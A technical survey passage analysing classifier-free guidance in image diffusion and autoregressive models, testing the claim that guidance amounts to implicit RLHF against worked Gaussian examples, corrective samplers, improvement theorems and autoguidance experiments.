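q(x) ∝ p(x | c) · [p(x | c)/p(x)]ʷ ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)¹⁺ʷ

*Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) states this idea most boldly, describing CFG as "secretly doing RLHF". The theorem behind the phrase is sound, but it concerns training a different kind of model on the guided scores. Ordinary guided sampling does not in general produce q, even with perfect scores.

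### What Luo's theorem proves

A one-step generator turns random noise into a finished image in a single pass through a network. Developers usually build one by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a diffusion model, its teacher. Luo adds a reward to this training. For each prompt c, the student minimises

−E[r(x, c)] + β ∫ h(t) · KL(student at noise level t ‖ teacher at noise level t) dt

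The penalty compares the student's and the teacher's images after adding the same amount of noise to both, because a diffusion model supplies scores for noisy images. The function h(t) sets how much each noise level counts. For the reward, Luo chooses the log-likelihood ratio summed over the same noise levels:

r(x, c) = ∫ h(t) · E[log p(xₜ | c) − log p(xₜ)] dt

Two forces then act on a noisy student image. The reward pushes it in the direction h(t)·[s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)], and the penalty pushes it in the direction β·h(t)·[s(xₜ | c) − s_student(xₜ)]. Their sum is

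β·h(t) · { s(xₜ | c) + (1/β)·[s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)] − s_student(xₜ) }

The first two terms in the curly brackets are the guided score with w = 1/β. A student that imitates a guided teacher therefore receives the same updates as one that imitates an unguided teacher while also maximising the implicit reward (Luo, Theorem 3.4).

The theorem gives the direction of each update, and it is easy to read more into it than that. Up to a constant, the student's loss is a weighted sum of KL divergences from the distributions

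qₜ(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | c) · [p(xₜ | c)/p(xₜ)]ʷ

with one such distribution for every noise level. Luo's proof finds the best distribution at each level separately, which is qₜ, and then sums over levels. But a student has only one distribution of clean images, and this determines all its noisy ones. In general no distribution of clean images turns into qₜ at every level, so the best student is a compromise that depends on h.

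A remark after the theorem extends it to ordinary sampling. It describes CFG as RLHF at inference time, without training, and suggests that this helps explain why people prefer guided images. But ordinary sampling has no student and minimises no loss. The sampler follows the guided score from one noise level to the next, and the theorem does not establish where the sampler ends up.

### What the preference scores measure

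Luo's best student model scored 1.24 on ImageReward, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. This score is weak evidence about the implicit reward, because the student was also trained to maximise ImageReward. When the same student was trained with a guided teacher (w = 3.5) and no explicit reward, it scored 0.74, below the 0.82 of the multi-step model it imitated.

Another of Luo's comparisons isolates guidance better, because Luo held the explicit reward fixed for a student of Stable Diffusion 1.5 while raising w from 0.5 to 3.5. ImageReward barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45, and an aesthetic quality score fell from 5.44 to 5.30. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose from 30.33 to 31.00. One would expect this if the implicit reward measures how strongly an image indicates its prompt. Luo concludes that CFG is not perfectly aligned with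 human preferences.

The follow-up by Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *David and Goliath*, reports results more favourable to the implicit reward. They trained students of a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, with the same KL penalty. The student with neither guidance nor an explicit reward scored 0.846 on ImageReward. Guidance alone raised this to 1.058, and adding an explicit reward, this time from the preference network PickScore, raised it only to 1.061. Training on the implicit reward can therefore substantially improve a separate measure of preference. These results are for distilled students, so they do not show which distribution a guided diffusion sampler produces.

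The follow-up also replaces the KL penalty, because students trained with it tended to collapse into oversaturated, painting-like images. The new penalty depends on the distance between the student's and the teacher's scores. With this penalty, guiding the teacher and adding the implicit reward separately are different procedures. When Luo and colleagues tested both, the separate reward did slightly better on ImageReward (1.082 against 1.067) and the guided teacher did better on PickScore (0.2304 against 0.2263). So even in distillation, the equivalence between guidance and the implicit reward depends on using a KL penalty.

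### Why guided sampling misses the tilted distribution

To produce q, a diffusion sampler needs the score of q with noise added, so the tilting must come before the noise. CFG instead supplies the score of distributions that are tilted after noise is added. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) and *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) both trace the failure of the distribution claim to this difference in order. Bradley and Nakkiran note that earlier work had pointed it out, but that much of the literature ignores it.

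The error has a simple form. A noisy image xₜ could have come from many clean images x. Let E[ · | xₜ] be the average over these possibilities under the unconditional model. Then

score needed = s(xₜ) + ∇ log E[ p(c | x)¹⁺ʷ | xₜ ]

score used by CFG = s(xₜ) + ∇ log ( E[ p(c | x) | xₜ ] )¹⁺ʷ

The first formula raises the classifier's probability to a power and then averages. The second averages first, and in general the results differ.

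Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to have come from an unmistakable image of a malamute or of a husky. For the label "malamute", p(c | x) is 1 or 0, and raising it to a power changes nothing, so the average is 0.5 in both formulas before CFG applies its power. If a small change to the noisy picture makes the malamute 60 per cent likely, the logarithm in the first formula rises by log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. With w = 2, the logarithm in the second formula rises three times as much, by 0.55. CFG therefore pushes the picture towards "malamute" three times as hard as it should. The two formulas agree once the noise is almost gone, because only one clean image is then plausible, but by then the sampler has already determined most of the picture.

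### A Gaussian example

Bradley and Nakkiran work out a case in which every distribution is known exactly. An "image" is a single number x and so is its label c. Labels follow N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and x is the label plus independent noise from N(0, 1). For the label c = 0, the conditional model is N(0, 1) and the unconditional model is N(0, 2). The log-likelihood ratio is

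r(x) = 0.347 − x²/4

so the reward is highest at zero. With w = 2, the tilted density is proportional to exp(−x²/2 − x²/2) = exp(−x²), which is a bell curve with variance 0.5.

Now add noise with variance t. (Leaving x unscaled makes the algebra shorter and does not affect the result.) The conditional and unconditional variances become 1 + t and 2 + t, and the guided score is

−x · [3/(1 + t) − 2/(2 + t)]

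At t = 1 the guided score is −0.83x. The tilted distribution with the same noise has variance 1.5, so the correct score is −0.67x. The guided score therefore pulls towards zero 25 per cent too strongly, and the pull is too strong at every noise level above zero.

The effect on the output depends on the sampler. A deterministic sampler (DDIM) adds no fresh noise and follows the equation dx/dt = −½ · (guided score) from high noise to low. The solution is

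xₜ = constant · (1 + t)^(3/2) / (2 + t)

At a very high noise level T, the variance of x is about T, and so is the square of (1 + T)^(3/2)/(2 + T). The constant therefore has variance 1, and the variance of x at t = 0 is (1/2)² = 0.25. A stochastic sampler (DDPM) uses twice the score and adds fresh noise at each step. Bradley and Nakkiran derive its variance as (2 − 2⁻²ʷ)/(2w + 1), which is 0.3875 for w = 2. Without guidance, both samplers would give the correct variance of 1.

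The KL divergence of a bell curve with variance v from the conditional model is ½(v − 1 − log v). This is enough to compare the results on the penalised objective with β = 1/2:

| | Variance | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1/2 | β for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1 | 0.097 | 0 | 0.097 | Infinite |
| Tilted distribution | 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.097 | 0.173 | 0.50 |
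| Stochastic sampler | 0.3875 | 0.250 | 0.168 | 0.166 | 0.32 |
| Deterministic sampler | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.318 | 0.125 | 0.17 |

Both samplers achieve more reward than the tilted distribution, but the extra reward is smaller than the extra KL penalty. The stochastic sampler still comes close to the best possible penalised objective, while the deterministic one loses about two thirds of the available gain. The deterministic sampler does even worse at higher guidance strengths. With w = 5 and β = 1/5, its objective is 0.089, below the 0.097 of the model without guidance.

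The gap between the samplers also widens with w. The tilted variance is 2/(w + 2), the stochastic variance approaches about half of that, and the deterministic variance is 2⁻ʷ, which shrinks exponentially. (Bradley and Nakkiran's text says that the stochastic variance is about twice the tilted one, but their formulas give half.)

The last column of the table is consistent with a weaker version of the distribution claim. Every normal distribution with mean zero and variance below 1 is a tilt of N(0, 1) by this reward, for some β. The deterministic sampler's output at w = 2 exactly matches the tilted distribution at w = 6, and its output at w = 4 matches the tilted distribution at w = 30. In this example, CFG optimises the right reward, but at a different strength from the one the user set.

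### Luo's summed reward in the same example

The tilted distribution q is defined only for clean images, but Luo's reward and penalty are sums over noise levels, so we can also use the Gaussian example to check Luo's remark across noise levels. For w = 2, a student with variance (2 − t)/(4 + t) would match qₜ exactly at noise level t. This variance is 0.5 at t = 0, 0.2 at t = 1 and zero at t = 2. Above t = 2 it would have to be negative, so no student can match qₜ there.

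The best compromise depends on h. If every unit of noise variance counts equally, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

log v + w · log 2 = 0

and hence v = 2⁻ʷ, which is precisely the variance of the deterministic sampler. For this choice of h, Luo's remark is exactly right about the deterministic sampler at every guidance strength, with β = 1/w.

This gives Luo limited support. The stochastic sampler uses the same guided scores but produces a different variance, so it does not optimise the same objective. Putting most of the weight on low noise levels would move the best variance towards 0.5, and putting it on high ones would move it towards zero. The calculation also requires all the scores to be proportional to x, which is not true of real images, and Luo's proof has no argument to replace this condition.

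### When no value of β fits

Even the weaker claim that CFG optimises the log-likelihood ratio at some other β fails for distributions with separate clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues give the clearest case. Take two equally common classes that never produce the same output, for example one spread over the interval from 1 to 2 and the other from −2 to −1. Any output of the first class could only have come from that class, so all its outputs have the same log-likelihood ratio, log 2. Because this reward is constant, tilting the conditional distribution by it changes nothing, whatever the β or guidance strength.

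By contrast, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for large w, the deterministic guided sampler almost always produces values near 2, the edge farthest from the other class. The probability of a sample outside this region falls exponentially with w, although the region shrinks slowly as w grows. No β can account for this concentration, and guidance cannot raise the average log-likelihood ratio, which was already at its maximum.

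The cause is the overlap between the classes at high noise. There, a noisy sample may still belong to either class, and CFG exaggerates the push away from the wrong one. The sample overshoots the interval from 1 to 2 and comes back as the noise disappears, stopping near the far edge. (Luo's summed reward does favour the far edge, since noise is less likely to make those outputs look like the other class. This example therefore refutes the claim for the ordinary log-likelihood ratio and leaves Luo's version open.)

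Bradley and Nakkiran study a similar case with two bell curves of variance 1, centred on −3 and 3. The curves hardly overlap, so tilting the left one leaves it almost exactly N(−3, 1). In their simulations with exact scores, both samplers shifted the average away from −3, and the deterministic sampler's output was visibly asymmetrical. Solving that sampler's equation numerically for w = 2 gives a median of about −4.0. A true tilt by the log-likelihood ratio would need a strength of roughly a billion to move the median that far.

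When the curves overlap more, the tilted distribution moves, but much less than the guided samples do. For bell curves centred on −1 and 1, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that almost all guided samples for the right-hand class lie above √w once w is large enough. The peak of the tilted distribution moves only about as fast as ½ log w. At w = 100, √w is 10, while the peak is at about 2.5.

Errors in a real network's scores add another problem. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any level of score error, however small, there are cases in which strong enough guidance takes almost every sample outside the range of the data. This happens because the overshoot carries samples into regions where the network had little training data, and a small error there can prevent them from returning. The KL divergence from the conditional model is then infinite, and even a reward fitted to the sampler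 afterwards cannot account for its outputs.

They therefore recommend that, for data in well-separated classes, users choose the largest guidance strength w at which samples do not swing out past the data and return. Tests on synthetic data and image classification datasets supported this rule, which is based on the path of the samples and does not involve a reward.

### What the stochastic sampler does instead

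Bradley and Nakkiran offer an account of what CFG does with the stochastic sampler. Their account uses Langevin dynamics, a general method for sampling from any distribution whose score is known. Each step moves the sample slightly along the score and adds a little noise, and after enough steps the samples follow the target distribution.

With infinitely small steps, stochastic CFG is provably the same as alternating between two operations. The first is an unguided deterministic denoising step for the conditional model. The second is one Langevin step towards the tilted noisy distribution at the current noise level, with guidance strength 2w. The strength doubles because the stochastic sampler uses twice the guided score, or 2s(xₜ | c) + 2w·[s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)]. The denoising step accounts for one copy of s(xₜ | c), which leaves s(xₜ | c) + 2w·[s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)] for the Langevin step.

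In the Gaussian example with w = 2, the Langevin steps therefore target strength 4, at which the tilted distribution on clean data has variance 1/3. The denoising steps pull the variance towards the conditional value of 1, and one Langevin step per noise level is too few to cancel that pull completely, so the actual variance of 0.3875 lies between the two.

This account includes a tilt by the log-likelihood ratio, but the target changes with the noise level before the sampler can reach it. It also leaves out the deterministic sampler, which is more common in practice. Bradley and Nakkiran observe that the two samplers often give similar images even though they behave differently in theory, and do not fully explain why. In a simulation with three clusters, the samplers became more alike as the clusters overlapped more.

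Nobody has a simple formula for the output distribution in general. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reports that Jiang and Ma (2026) write this distribution as a correction that accumulates along a sample's whole path. Two samples that end at similar images may have accumulated different corrections, so a reward computed from the finished image and the two models' likelihoods may not be enough to predict how often that image appears.

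### Samplers that restore the tilted distribution

Several methods do sample from q, at least in the limit of unlimited computation. The most direct method takes more Langevin steps at each noise level, until the samples follow the tilted noisy distribution, and then moves to slightly lower noise. At zero noise, the tilted noisy distribution is q, so the errors at higher noise levels no longer matter. Du and others (2023) used this approach to combine several diffusion models, and Bradley and Nakkiran applied it to CFG.

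Each Langevin step evaluates the network twice, for the conditional and unconditional scores, and each denoising step evaluates it once more. With 1,000 noise levels and ten Langevin steps at each, one image takes 21,000 network evaluations, compared with 2,000 for CFG with the same number of levels. Ten steps per level may still be too few when q has well-separated clusters, because Langevin dynamics crosses the gaps between them very slowly.

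Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the sampler with a population of samples, called particles. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which starts many particles from pure noise. Each step moves every particle, weights it to make up for the difference between this move and the correct one, and then redraws the population in proportion to the weights, so that particles with high weights are copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.

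For stochastic CFG the weight has a convenient form. As the sampler removes a small amount dt of noise variance, it adds

½ · w(1 + w) · ‖s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)‖² · dt

to the logarithm of the particle's weight. This is the amount by which the tilted noisy distributions fail to obey the equation for the spread of noise. The formula uses only the two scores that CFG has already computed. In the Gaussian example, the difference between the scores is largest for particles far from zero. The weights favour these particles and widen the distribution from 0.3875 to the correct 0.5.

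*Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted generative priors* (2026) describes weighting and resampling as a way to correct the bias in guidance, and includes *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) among the methods that do this. Using a hundred particles takes a hundred times as much computation as drawing one sample, and the result is exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles. With a small population, a few particles can acquire nearly all the weight, which makes the final images near-copies of one another.

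A third family of methods searches over the initial noise without changing the denoising process. The program proposes a change to the noise, generates the corresponding image, and accepts or rejects the change so that the images eventually follow the tilted distribution. *Interacting particle guidance* notes that these methods, too, are exact only in the limit of a long run. Developers can also fine-tune the model to sample from q, which moves the extra computation from generation to training.

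### Whether corrected samples look better

The evidence here is thin. Bradley and Nakkiran tested their method on Stable Diffusion XL, mainly to check the theory. They first compared 200 steps of stochastic CFG with 100 denoising steps, each paired with one Langevin step at the doubled strength. The images looked similar, as the theorem predicts.

They then varied the guidance strength and the number of Langevin steps separately, with 1,000 denoising steps. More Langevin steps tended to improve image quality, while stronger guidance tended to make the images follow the prompt more closely. With enough Langevin steps, some images were good without any guidance. But they judged a small number of examples by eye, and extra Langevin steps also reduce the sampler's numerical error. The better images are therefore weak evidence that the tilted distribution is a better target than what CFG produces.

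The Gaussian example suggests that, at the same w, a fully corrected sampler would produce more varied images than CFG, with a lower average log-likelihood ratio (0.222, compared with 0.250 for the stochastic sampler and 0.284 for the deterministic one). Users who turn up guidance to make images follow the prompt might see this as a loss, and would need a higher w to get the effect they were used to.

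## What guidance improves, and competing explanations

Jiao and colleagues prove the improvement claim without needing a formula for the distribution of guided samples. Their proof covers the stochastic sampler and one quantity, the expected value of 1/p(c | x). This reciprocal equals 1 when an image unmistakably carries the label and grows without limit as the label becomes less plausible. In the malamute and husky example, it is 1.67 for the ordinary dog, 6 for the blue-eyed dog and 1 for the five-legged dog. The malamute model's average is 2, and the theorem implies that guidance lowers such averages.

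### How the proof works

The proof assigns a value to every half-finished image, namely the reciprocal that it would lead to on average if the sampler carried on without guidance. For a noisy image xₜ this value has a simple form:

E[1/p(c | x) | xₜ, c] = 1/p(c | xₜ)

Without guidance, the value therefore stays constant on average as the noise disappears.

Now suppose that the sampler receives a small extra push g for a moment and then continues without guidance. Lemma 2 in the paper shows that the expected final result changes in proportion to how far g points along the gradient of the value. By the chain rule, this gradient is

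∇[1/p(c | xₜ)] = −[s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)] / p(c | xₜ)

CFG adds the term w·[s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)], which points in exactly the opposite direction. It therefore lowers the expected reciprocal, and the effect grows with the square of the difference between the scores.

A guided sampler receives a push at every step, so most pushes act on images that an unguided sampler might never have reached. The proof allows for this by valuing each push at the point where the guided sampler actually is. Adding up the pushes gives

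unguided average − guided average = w ∫ k(t) · E_guided[ ‖s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)‖² / p(c | xₜ) ] dt

where k(t) is a positive weight that depends only on the noise schedule. The right side cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the two scores agree wherever the guided sampler goes.

Jiao and colleagues derive this formula from a more general result. Theorem 1 concerns any positive reward. It takes the original model, multiplies it by the reward and renormalises, and then guides the sampler towards the reweighted model. Theorem 2 does the same for a positive cost J, except that the sampler moves away from the reweighted model. Corollary 1 applies Theorem 2 to CFG by choosing J = 1/p(c | x). Bayes' rule gives

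p(x | c) · 1/p(c | x) = p(x)/p(c)

so reweighting the conditional model by this cost produces the unconditional model. Moving away from the unconditional model, as CFG does, is therefore the same as moving away from the cost. Apart from constant multiples, no other cost turns the general method into CFG.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

The guarantee holds for any starting noise, but only on average over the fresh noise that the sampler adds, so individual images can get worse. Jiao and colleagues checked this with two overlapping classes of numbers, using exact scores, 4,000 denoising steps and 10,000 runs for each of several guidance strengths between 0.01 and 10. They started each guided run from the same noise as an unguided one. At every strength, some guided samples had a lower label probability than their unguided partners, although the average reciprocal of the label probability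 fell as the guidance strength w rose.

The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, with 20 images for each of 1,000 classes. Here the label probabilities came from Inception v3, a separately trained image classifier, so the result does not depend on the generator's own implicit classifier. The theorem compares guided sampling only with w = 0, but in the experiments each increase in guidance strength tended to bring a further improvement.

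The theorem also does not show that CFG maximises anything. Minimising the expected reciprocal of the label probability would mean producing only the images for which that probability is highest. The formula contains no such optimum and no KL penalty, so it gives no way to judge whether the improvement justified the change in the distribution.

The theorem also does not prove that CFG raises the average log-likelihood ratio. The reciprocal and the ratio determine each other for a single image, but a lower average reciprocal does not imply a higher average ratio. Suppose two samples have label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. Their average reciprocal is 50.6. Changing the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.05 would reduce it to 15, but the average log-probability would also fall, from −2.36 to −2.65. The average reciprocal gives the most weight to the worst samples, so a procedure can lower it by improving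 those samples while making typical ones worse.

With well-separated classes, the guaranteed improvement can come from samples too rare to appear in practice. Bradley and Nakkiran used two bell curves of variance 1, centred on −3 and 3. For the right-hand class, the reciprocal is 1 + e⁻⁶ˣ, and its average over unguided samples is 2, yet almost every sample has a reciprocal very close to 1. Half of the excess over 1 comes from samples below −3, which the right-hand curve produces about once in a billion draws. The average over 10,000 draws would typically be about 1.01, leaving almost nothing for guidance to improve.

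The proof does not rely on any special property of labels, either. Let p₂ be any second model that covers the same outputs, and choose the cost function p₂(x)/p(x | c). Reweighting the conditional model by this cost gives p₂, so guiding the sampler away from p₂ lowers the average of p₂(x)/p(x | c). This holds with exact scores whether p₂ is the unconditional model, a badly trained model or a model of something irrelevant. The theorem does not explain why lowering this average should make images look better.

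### Stronger guidance in practice

Ho and Salimans found that the Inception score rose steadily with w, while FID improved slightly and then became much worse. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues looked more closely at this worsening in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024), using newer ImageNet models with 280 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured both FID and FD-DINOv2, which compares the same kind of statistics using a different image-recognition network.

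The best guidance strength, w, depended on the measure. For the smaller model, FID was best at w = 0.4 and FD-DINOv2 at w = 0.9. For the larger one, the best values were 0.2 and 0.7 respectively. Users who choose w by eye often prefer much higher values. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion XL's images are varied at low strengths but fuzzy and lacking in detail. Raising w makes them crisper but also more alike, and it oversaturates their colours.

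These effects arise at different stages of sampling. At high noise levels, guidance pulls the images towards a handful of templates for each prompt. At middle noise levels, it makes the sampler favour particular features more strongly, which produces the crisp look. Near the end, it makes little difference. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore applied guidance only in the middle and sampled from the conditional model at all other steps. For the larger model, guiding only 6 of the 32 steps improved the best FID from 1.81 to 1.40, and the best w rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The FID of a diffusion transformer, which uses a different network design, improved from 3.04 to 2.40.

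Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator's output covers. Restricting guidance to the middle of sampling improved recall without much effect on precision. Full guidance therefore reduces variety more than is needed to make images look crisp.

Scores from models of human preference are less consistent. With distilled students, guidance hardly changed ImageReward in Luo's first experiments but raised it substantially in the follow-up. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, the high-scoring images were visibly too bright. Strong guidance can therefore raise a preference score without improving the image, so these scores are a poor test of whether guidance is too strong.

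### Is this over-optimisation?

As CFG gets stronger, label probability keeps rising after FID has started to deteriorate. This is not enough to show over-optimisation, because FID measures variety as well as the quality of individual images, and optimising even a perfect reward reduces variety. For example, tilting a model more and more strongly towards excellent images would eventually worsen its FID, because the real images used for comparison also include ordinary ones.

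Some of the damage comes from the sampler rather than the reward. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example in which they know all the scores exactly. The conditional distribution has two clusters. With w = 5 at every noise level, guidance pushes the samples far outside the distribution early on, and one cluster disappears almost completely. Switching guidance off at high noise levels brings the cluster back, although w is still 5 at the remaining levels. If the log-likelihood ratio itself caused the loss, strong guidance at those remaining levels should also have made the cluster disappear.

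Limited guidance works in real models, which suggests that a similar overshoot causes much of their loss of variety. It also reduced the oversaturation in Stable Diffusion XL. These results do not rule out over-optimisation, because the researchers did not measure the log-likelihood ratio each method achieved.

Autoregressive image models, which generate a picture as a sequence of visual tokens, provide a clearer case. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) chose the token with the highest log-likelihood ratio at each position, ignoring how likely the token itself was. Greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, does the same as w approaches infinity. The pictures had richer colours and more detail than ordinary guided ones, but their textures were excessively complex. The sampler followed the implicit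 reward exactly at every step, with no diffusion process to distort it, and the result was worse than at a moderate guidance strength. So CFG's reward can be over-optimised, even if the decline in FID for diffusion models is weak evidence of it.

### Guidance as error correction

A different explanation starts from the flaws of the trained network. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, argue that training heavily penalises a model for giving any real image a very low probability. A network of limited capacity therefore spreads its probability too widely, including over strange or broken images that hardly occur in the data.

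The unconditional network has a harder task, because it must cover all classes, and it usually gets a small share of the training. Its probability is therefore spread even more widely than the conditional network's. For the smaller ImageNet model, the FID was 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without them. Because of this wider spread, moving an image towards regions where the conditional model assigns more probability relative to the unconditional one tends to bring it closer to the real data, in addition to making its class clearer.

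If this explanation is right, the label should be unnecessary. Karras and colleagues tested this with autoguidance, which replaces the unconditional model with a weaker version of the main model:

guided score = s_main(xₜ | c) + w · [s_main(xₜ | c) − s_weak(xₜ | c)]

Both models receive the same label. For the smaller main model, the weak model was one size smaller and had a sixteenth of the training. The table gives the best scores (lower is better) on 512-by-512-pixel ImageNet images, with the corresponding w in brackets.

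| | FID, smaller model | FID, larger model | FD-DINOv2, smaller model | FD-DINOv2, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 | 68.64 | 42.84 |
| CFG | 2.23 (0.4) | 1.81 (0.2) | 52.32 (0.9) | 33.09 (0.7) |
| CFG at middle noise levels | 1.68 (1.1) | 1.40 (1.0) | 46.25 (2.2) | 29.16 (1.9) |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 (1.1) | 1.25 (1.05) | 36.67 (1.45) | 24.18 (1.3) |

Autoguidance did best in every column. It also improved the FID of the unconditional model from 11.67 to 3.86, even though that model has no label whose probability guidance could raise. Neither result would be expected if guidance improved images only by making their class more recognisable.

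In the table, CFG lowered the smaller model's FID by 0.33 but the larger model's by only 0.10, and the larger model's best guidance strength was lower. This also fits the error-correction account, because better models have fewer errors to correct. An account based only on class probability does not explain why guidance would help less as the model improves.

Karras and colleagues judged the images mainly by these two distances and left tests with preference models to later work. In their examples, CFG tends to simplify a scene towards a standard depiction, while autoguidance keeps more of the original composition. They also blended the two methods in a text-to-image model, and hope the combination will give users a new form of artistic control.

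### Why the weaker model must make the right errors

We can still describe autoguidance as following a reward, log p_main(x | c) − log p_weak(x | c). Karras and colleagues note that this ratio measures how confidently an ideal classifier would attribute an image to the main model instead of the weak one. So autoguidance is evidence against class probability as the source of the improvement, but not against likelihood ratios in general.

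A further experiment shows why a likelihood ratio is not enough. Karras and colleagues deliberately damaged a good model, which had an FID of 2.56. They first used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. A dropout rate of 5 per cent worsened the FID to 4.98, and a rate of 10 per cent worsened it to 15.00. Guiding the less damaged version with the more damaged one brought the FID back to 2.55. They then made the input images noisier instead, which gave two versions with FIDs of 3.96 and 9.73, and guidance brought the FID back to 2.56. But when one version had dropout and the other had noisier inputs, guidance did not help at any strength.

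A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose real images vary in two independent directions, width and height, with a variance of 1 in each. The main model has the correct variance for height but a variance of 1.2 for width. The next table compares two weak models, both with w = 0.8, and assumes that the sampler reaches the tilted distribution:

| | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 1 | 1 |
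| Main model | 1.2 | 1 |
| Weak model with the same error, but larger | 1.6 | 1 |
| Result of guidance | 1 | 1 |
| Weak model with a different error | 1 | 1.6 |
| Result of guidance | 1.43 | 0.77 |

In both cases the tilt raises the average of its own log-likelihood ratio. With the first weak model, this corrects the main model completely. With the second, it worsens the error in width and adds an error in height. The error-correction account therefore predicts which likelihood ratios will be useful, while the reward account alone does not distinguish between them.

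It is harder to specify what makes two sets of errors compatible in a real network. Karras and colleagues found that cutting the weak model's training mattered more than cutting its size. Training it on less data did not help, and neither did storing the numbers in an already compressed network less precisely. Artificially damaging the finished main model to create the weak one did not work at all. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) nevertheless proposes a method of this kind, evaluating one network twice at each step, once normally and once with dropout, on the hypothesis that dropout enlarges the network's existing errors. This would avoid training a second model, but the earlier experiments give reason to doubt the hypothesis.

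In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) find that guidance pushes samples away from the boundaries between classes, where label information is mixed up and hard to learn. On this view, a high label probability improves an image because it leads the sampler to regions where the network is more accurate. If so, repairing the model near the boundaries should also help, and Zhao and Schwing report that a correction step aimed mainly at those regions was effective on various datasets.

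Work on high-dimensional data also suggests that perfect models would behave differently from real ones. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) concludes that the distortions CFG causes in low dimensions disappear as the number of dimensions approaches infinity. According to Jiao and colleagues, the result shows that under certain conditions guidance affects the output distribution less and less as the dimension grows. Yet guidance visibly changes images, which have thousands of dimensions. Either real image datasets do not meet those conditions, or much of the visible change has another source. Network error is an obvious candidate.

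### Which features guidance changes

Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that unguided images of different classes often shared the same overall structure when generated from the same starting noise. They measured this similarity by the FID between pairs of classes, where a low value means that the classes look alike. Classes generated without guidance were more alike than the same classes in the training data, and guidance made them more distinct. *MCLR* (2026) addresses this excess similarity during training.

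To explain the change, Li and colleagues study the best possible linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance of the training images. Covariance describes how strongly the pixels vary and which of them vary together. Take one pattern of variation, such as the contrast of a dog's facial markings. Let its mean and variance be μ_c and a within the class, and μ and b in the whole collection. With noise of variance σ², CFG adds the following to the score along this pattern:

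w/σ² · { [a/(a + σ²) − b/(b + σ²)] · (xₜ − μ_c) + [σ²/(b + σ²)] · (μ_c − μ) }

The last part, the mean shift, moves every sample by the same amount, in the direction from the overall average to the class average. The other part depends on whether the pattern varies more within the class or in the whole collection. If it varies more within the class (a > b), the bracket is positive and guidance exaggerates the markings the sample already has. If it varies more in the whole collection (b > a), guidance pulls the pattern back to the class mean, suppressing features that are common everywhere. Li and colleagues call these effects the positive and negative contrastive components.

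The formula is consistent with the reward account because its two parts add up to the gradient of the log-likelihood ratio between two Gaussians. The analysis therefore describes what CFG's reward favours when the models capture only means and covariances. In the previous section's Gaussian example, the class and the collection had the same mean and the class had the smaller variance, so only the suppression part of the formula remained, and guidance made the outputs less varied.

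The analysis is more specific than the claim that a label becomes more probable, because it predicts which patterns will grow, which will shrink and which will move together in all samples. It also explains why guidance can help. Li and colleagues note that a model which fully captured the data would already produce good conditional samples, and guidance would only distort them. They attribute the weakness of unguided samples partly to similar covariances across classes, which strongly influence networks that behave almost linearly.

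Real networks behave this way for much of the denoising process. Linear guidance had very similar effects to real guidance at high and moderate noise levels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two diverged at low noise levels, where realistic detail forms.

This divergence matters because a linear model cannot show where exaggeration stops. If a pattern has variance 4 in the class and 2 in the collection, with equal means, the log-likelihood ratio of the two bell curves grows as x²/8 and has no maximum. For w of 1 or more, the tilted distribution does not exist. In a real collection, the ratio cannot exceed −log p(c), so the reward must eventually level off. The contrastive components are more reliable as an explanation of how guidance lays out a picture than of its final details.

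### Repetition and texture

Autoregressive image models need another explanation because they have no denoising process. Zhou and colleagues studied three such models with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters. When the models always chose the most likely token, they produced images of almost a single colour without guidance and recognisable pictures with it.

They suspected that the models tend to repeat earlier tokens, and tested this by filling the first 20 per cent of an image with copies of one token. Without guidance, the models then repeated this token in 55 to 75 per cent of the remaining positions with a prompt and 52 to 75 per cent without one. The tendency to repeat therefore depends little on the prompt.

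Suppose that a picture has a blue background so far and that the next token could be more blue or the edge of a bowl:

| Logit | More blue | Edge of a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Without the prompt | 5 | 3 |
| Guided, w = 2 | 5 | 6 |

Blue has the highest logit both with and without the prompt, but the prompt doesn't change that logit, so the difference is zero. The prompt raises the bowl's logit by 1, and guidance adds this difference two more times, which puts the bowl above blue. Guidance cancels the preference for repetition that both sets of logits share and amplifies the texture that the prompt calls for.

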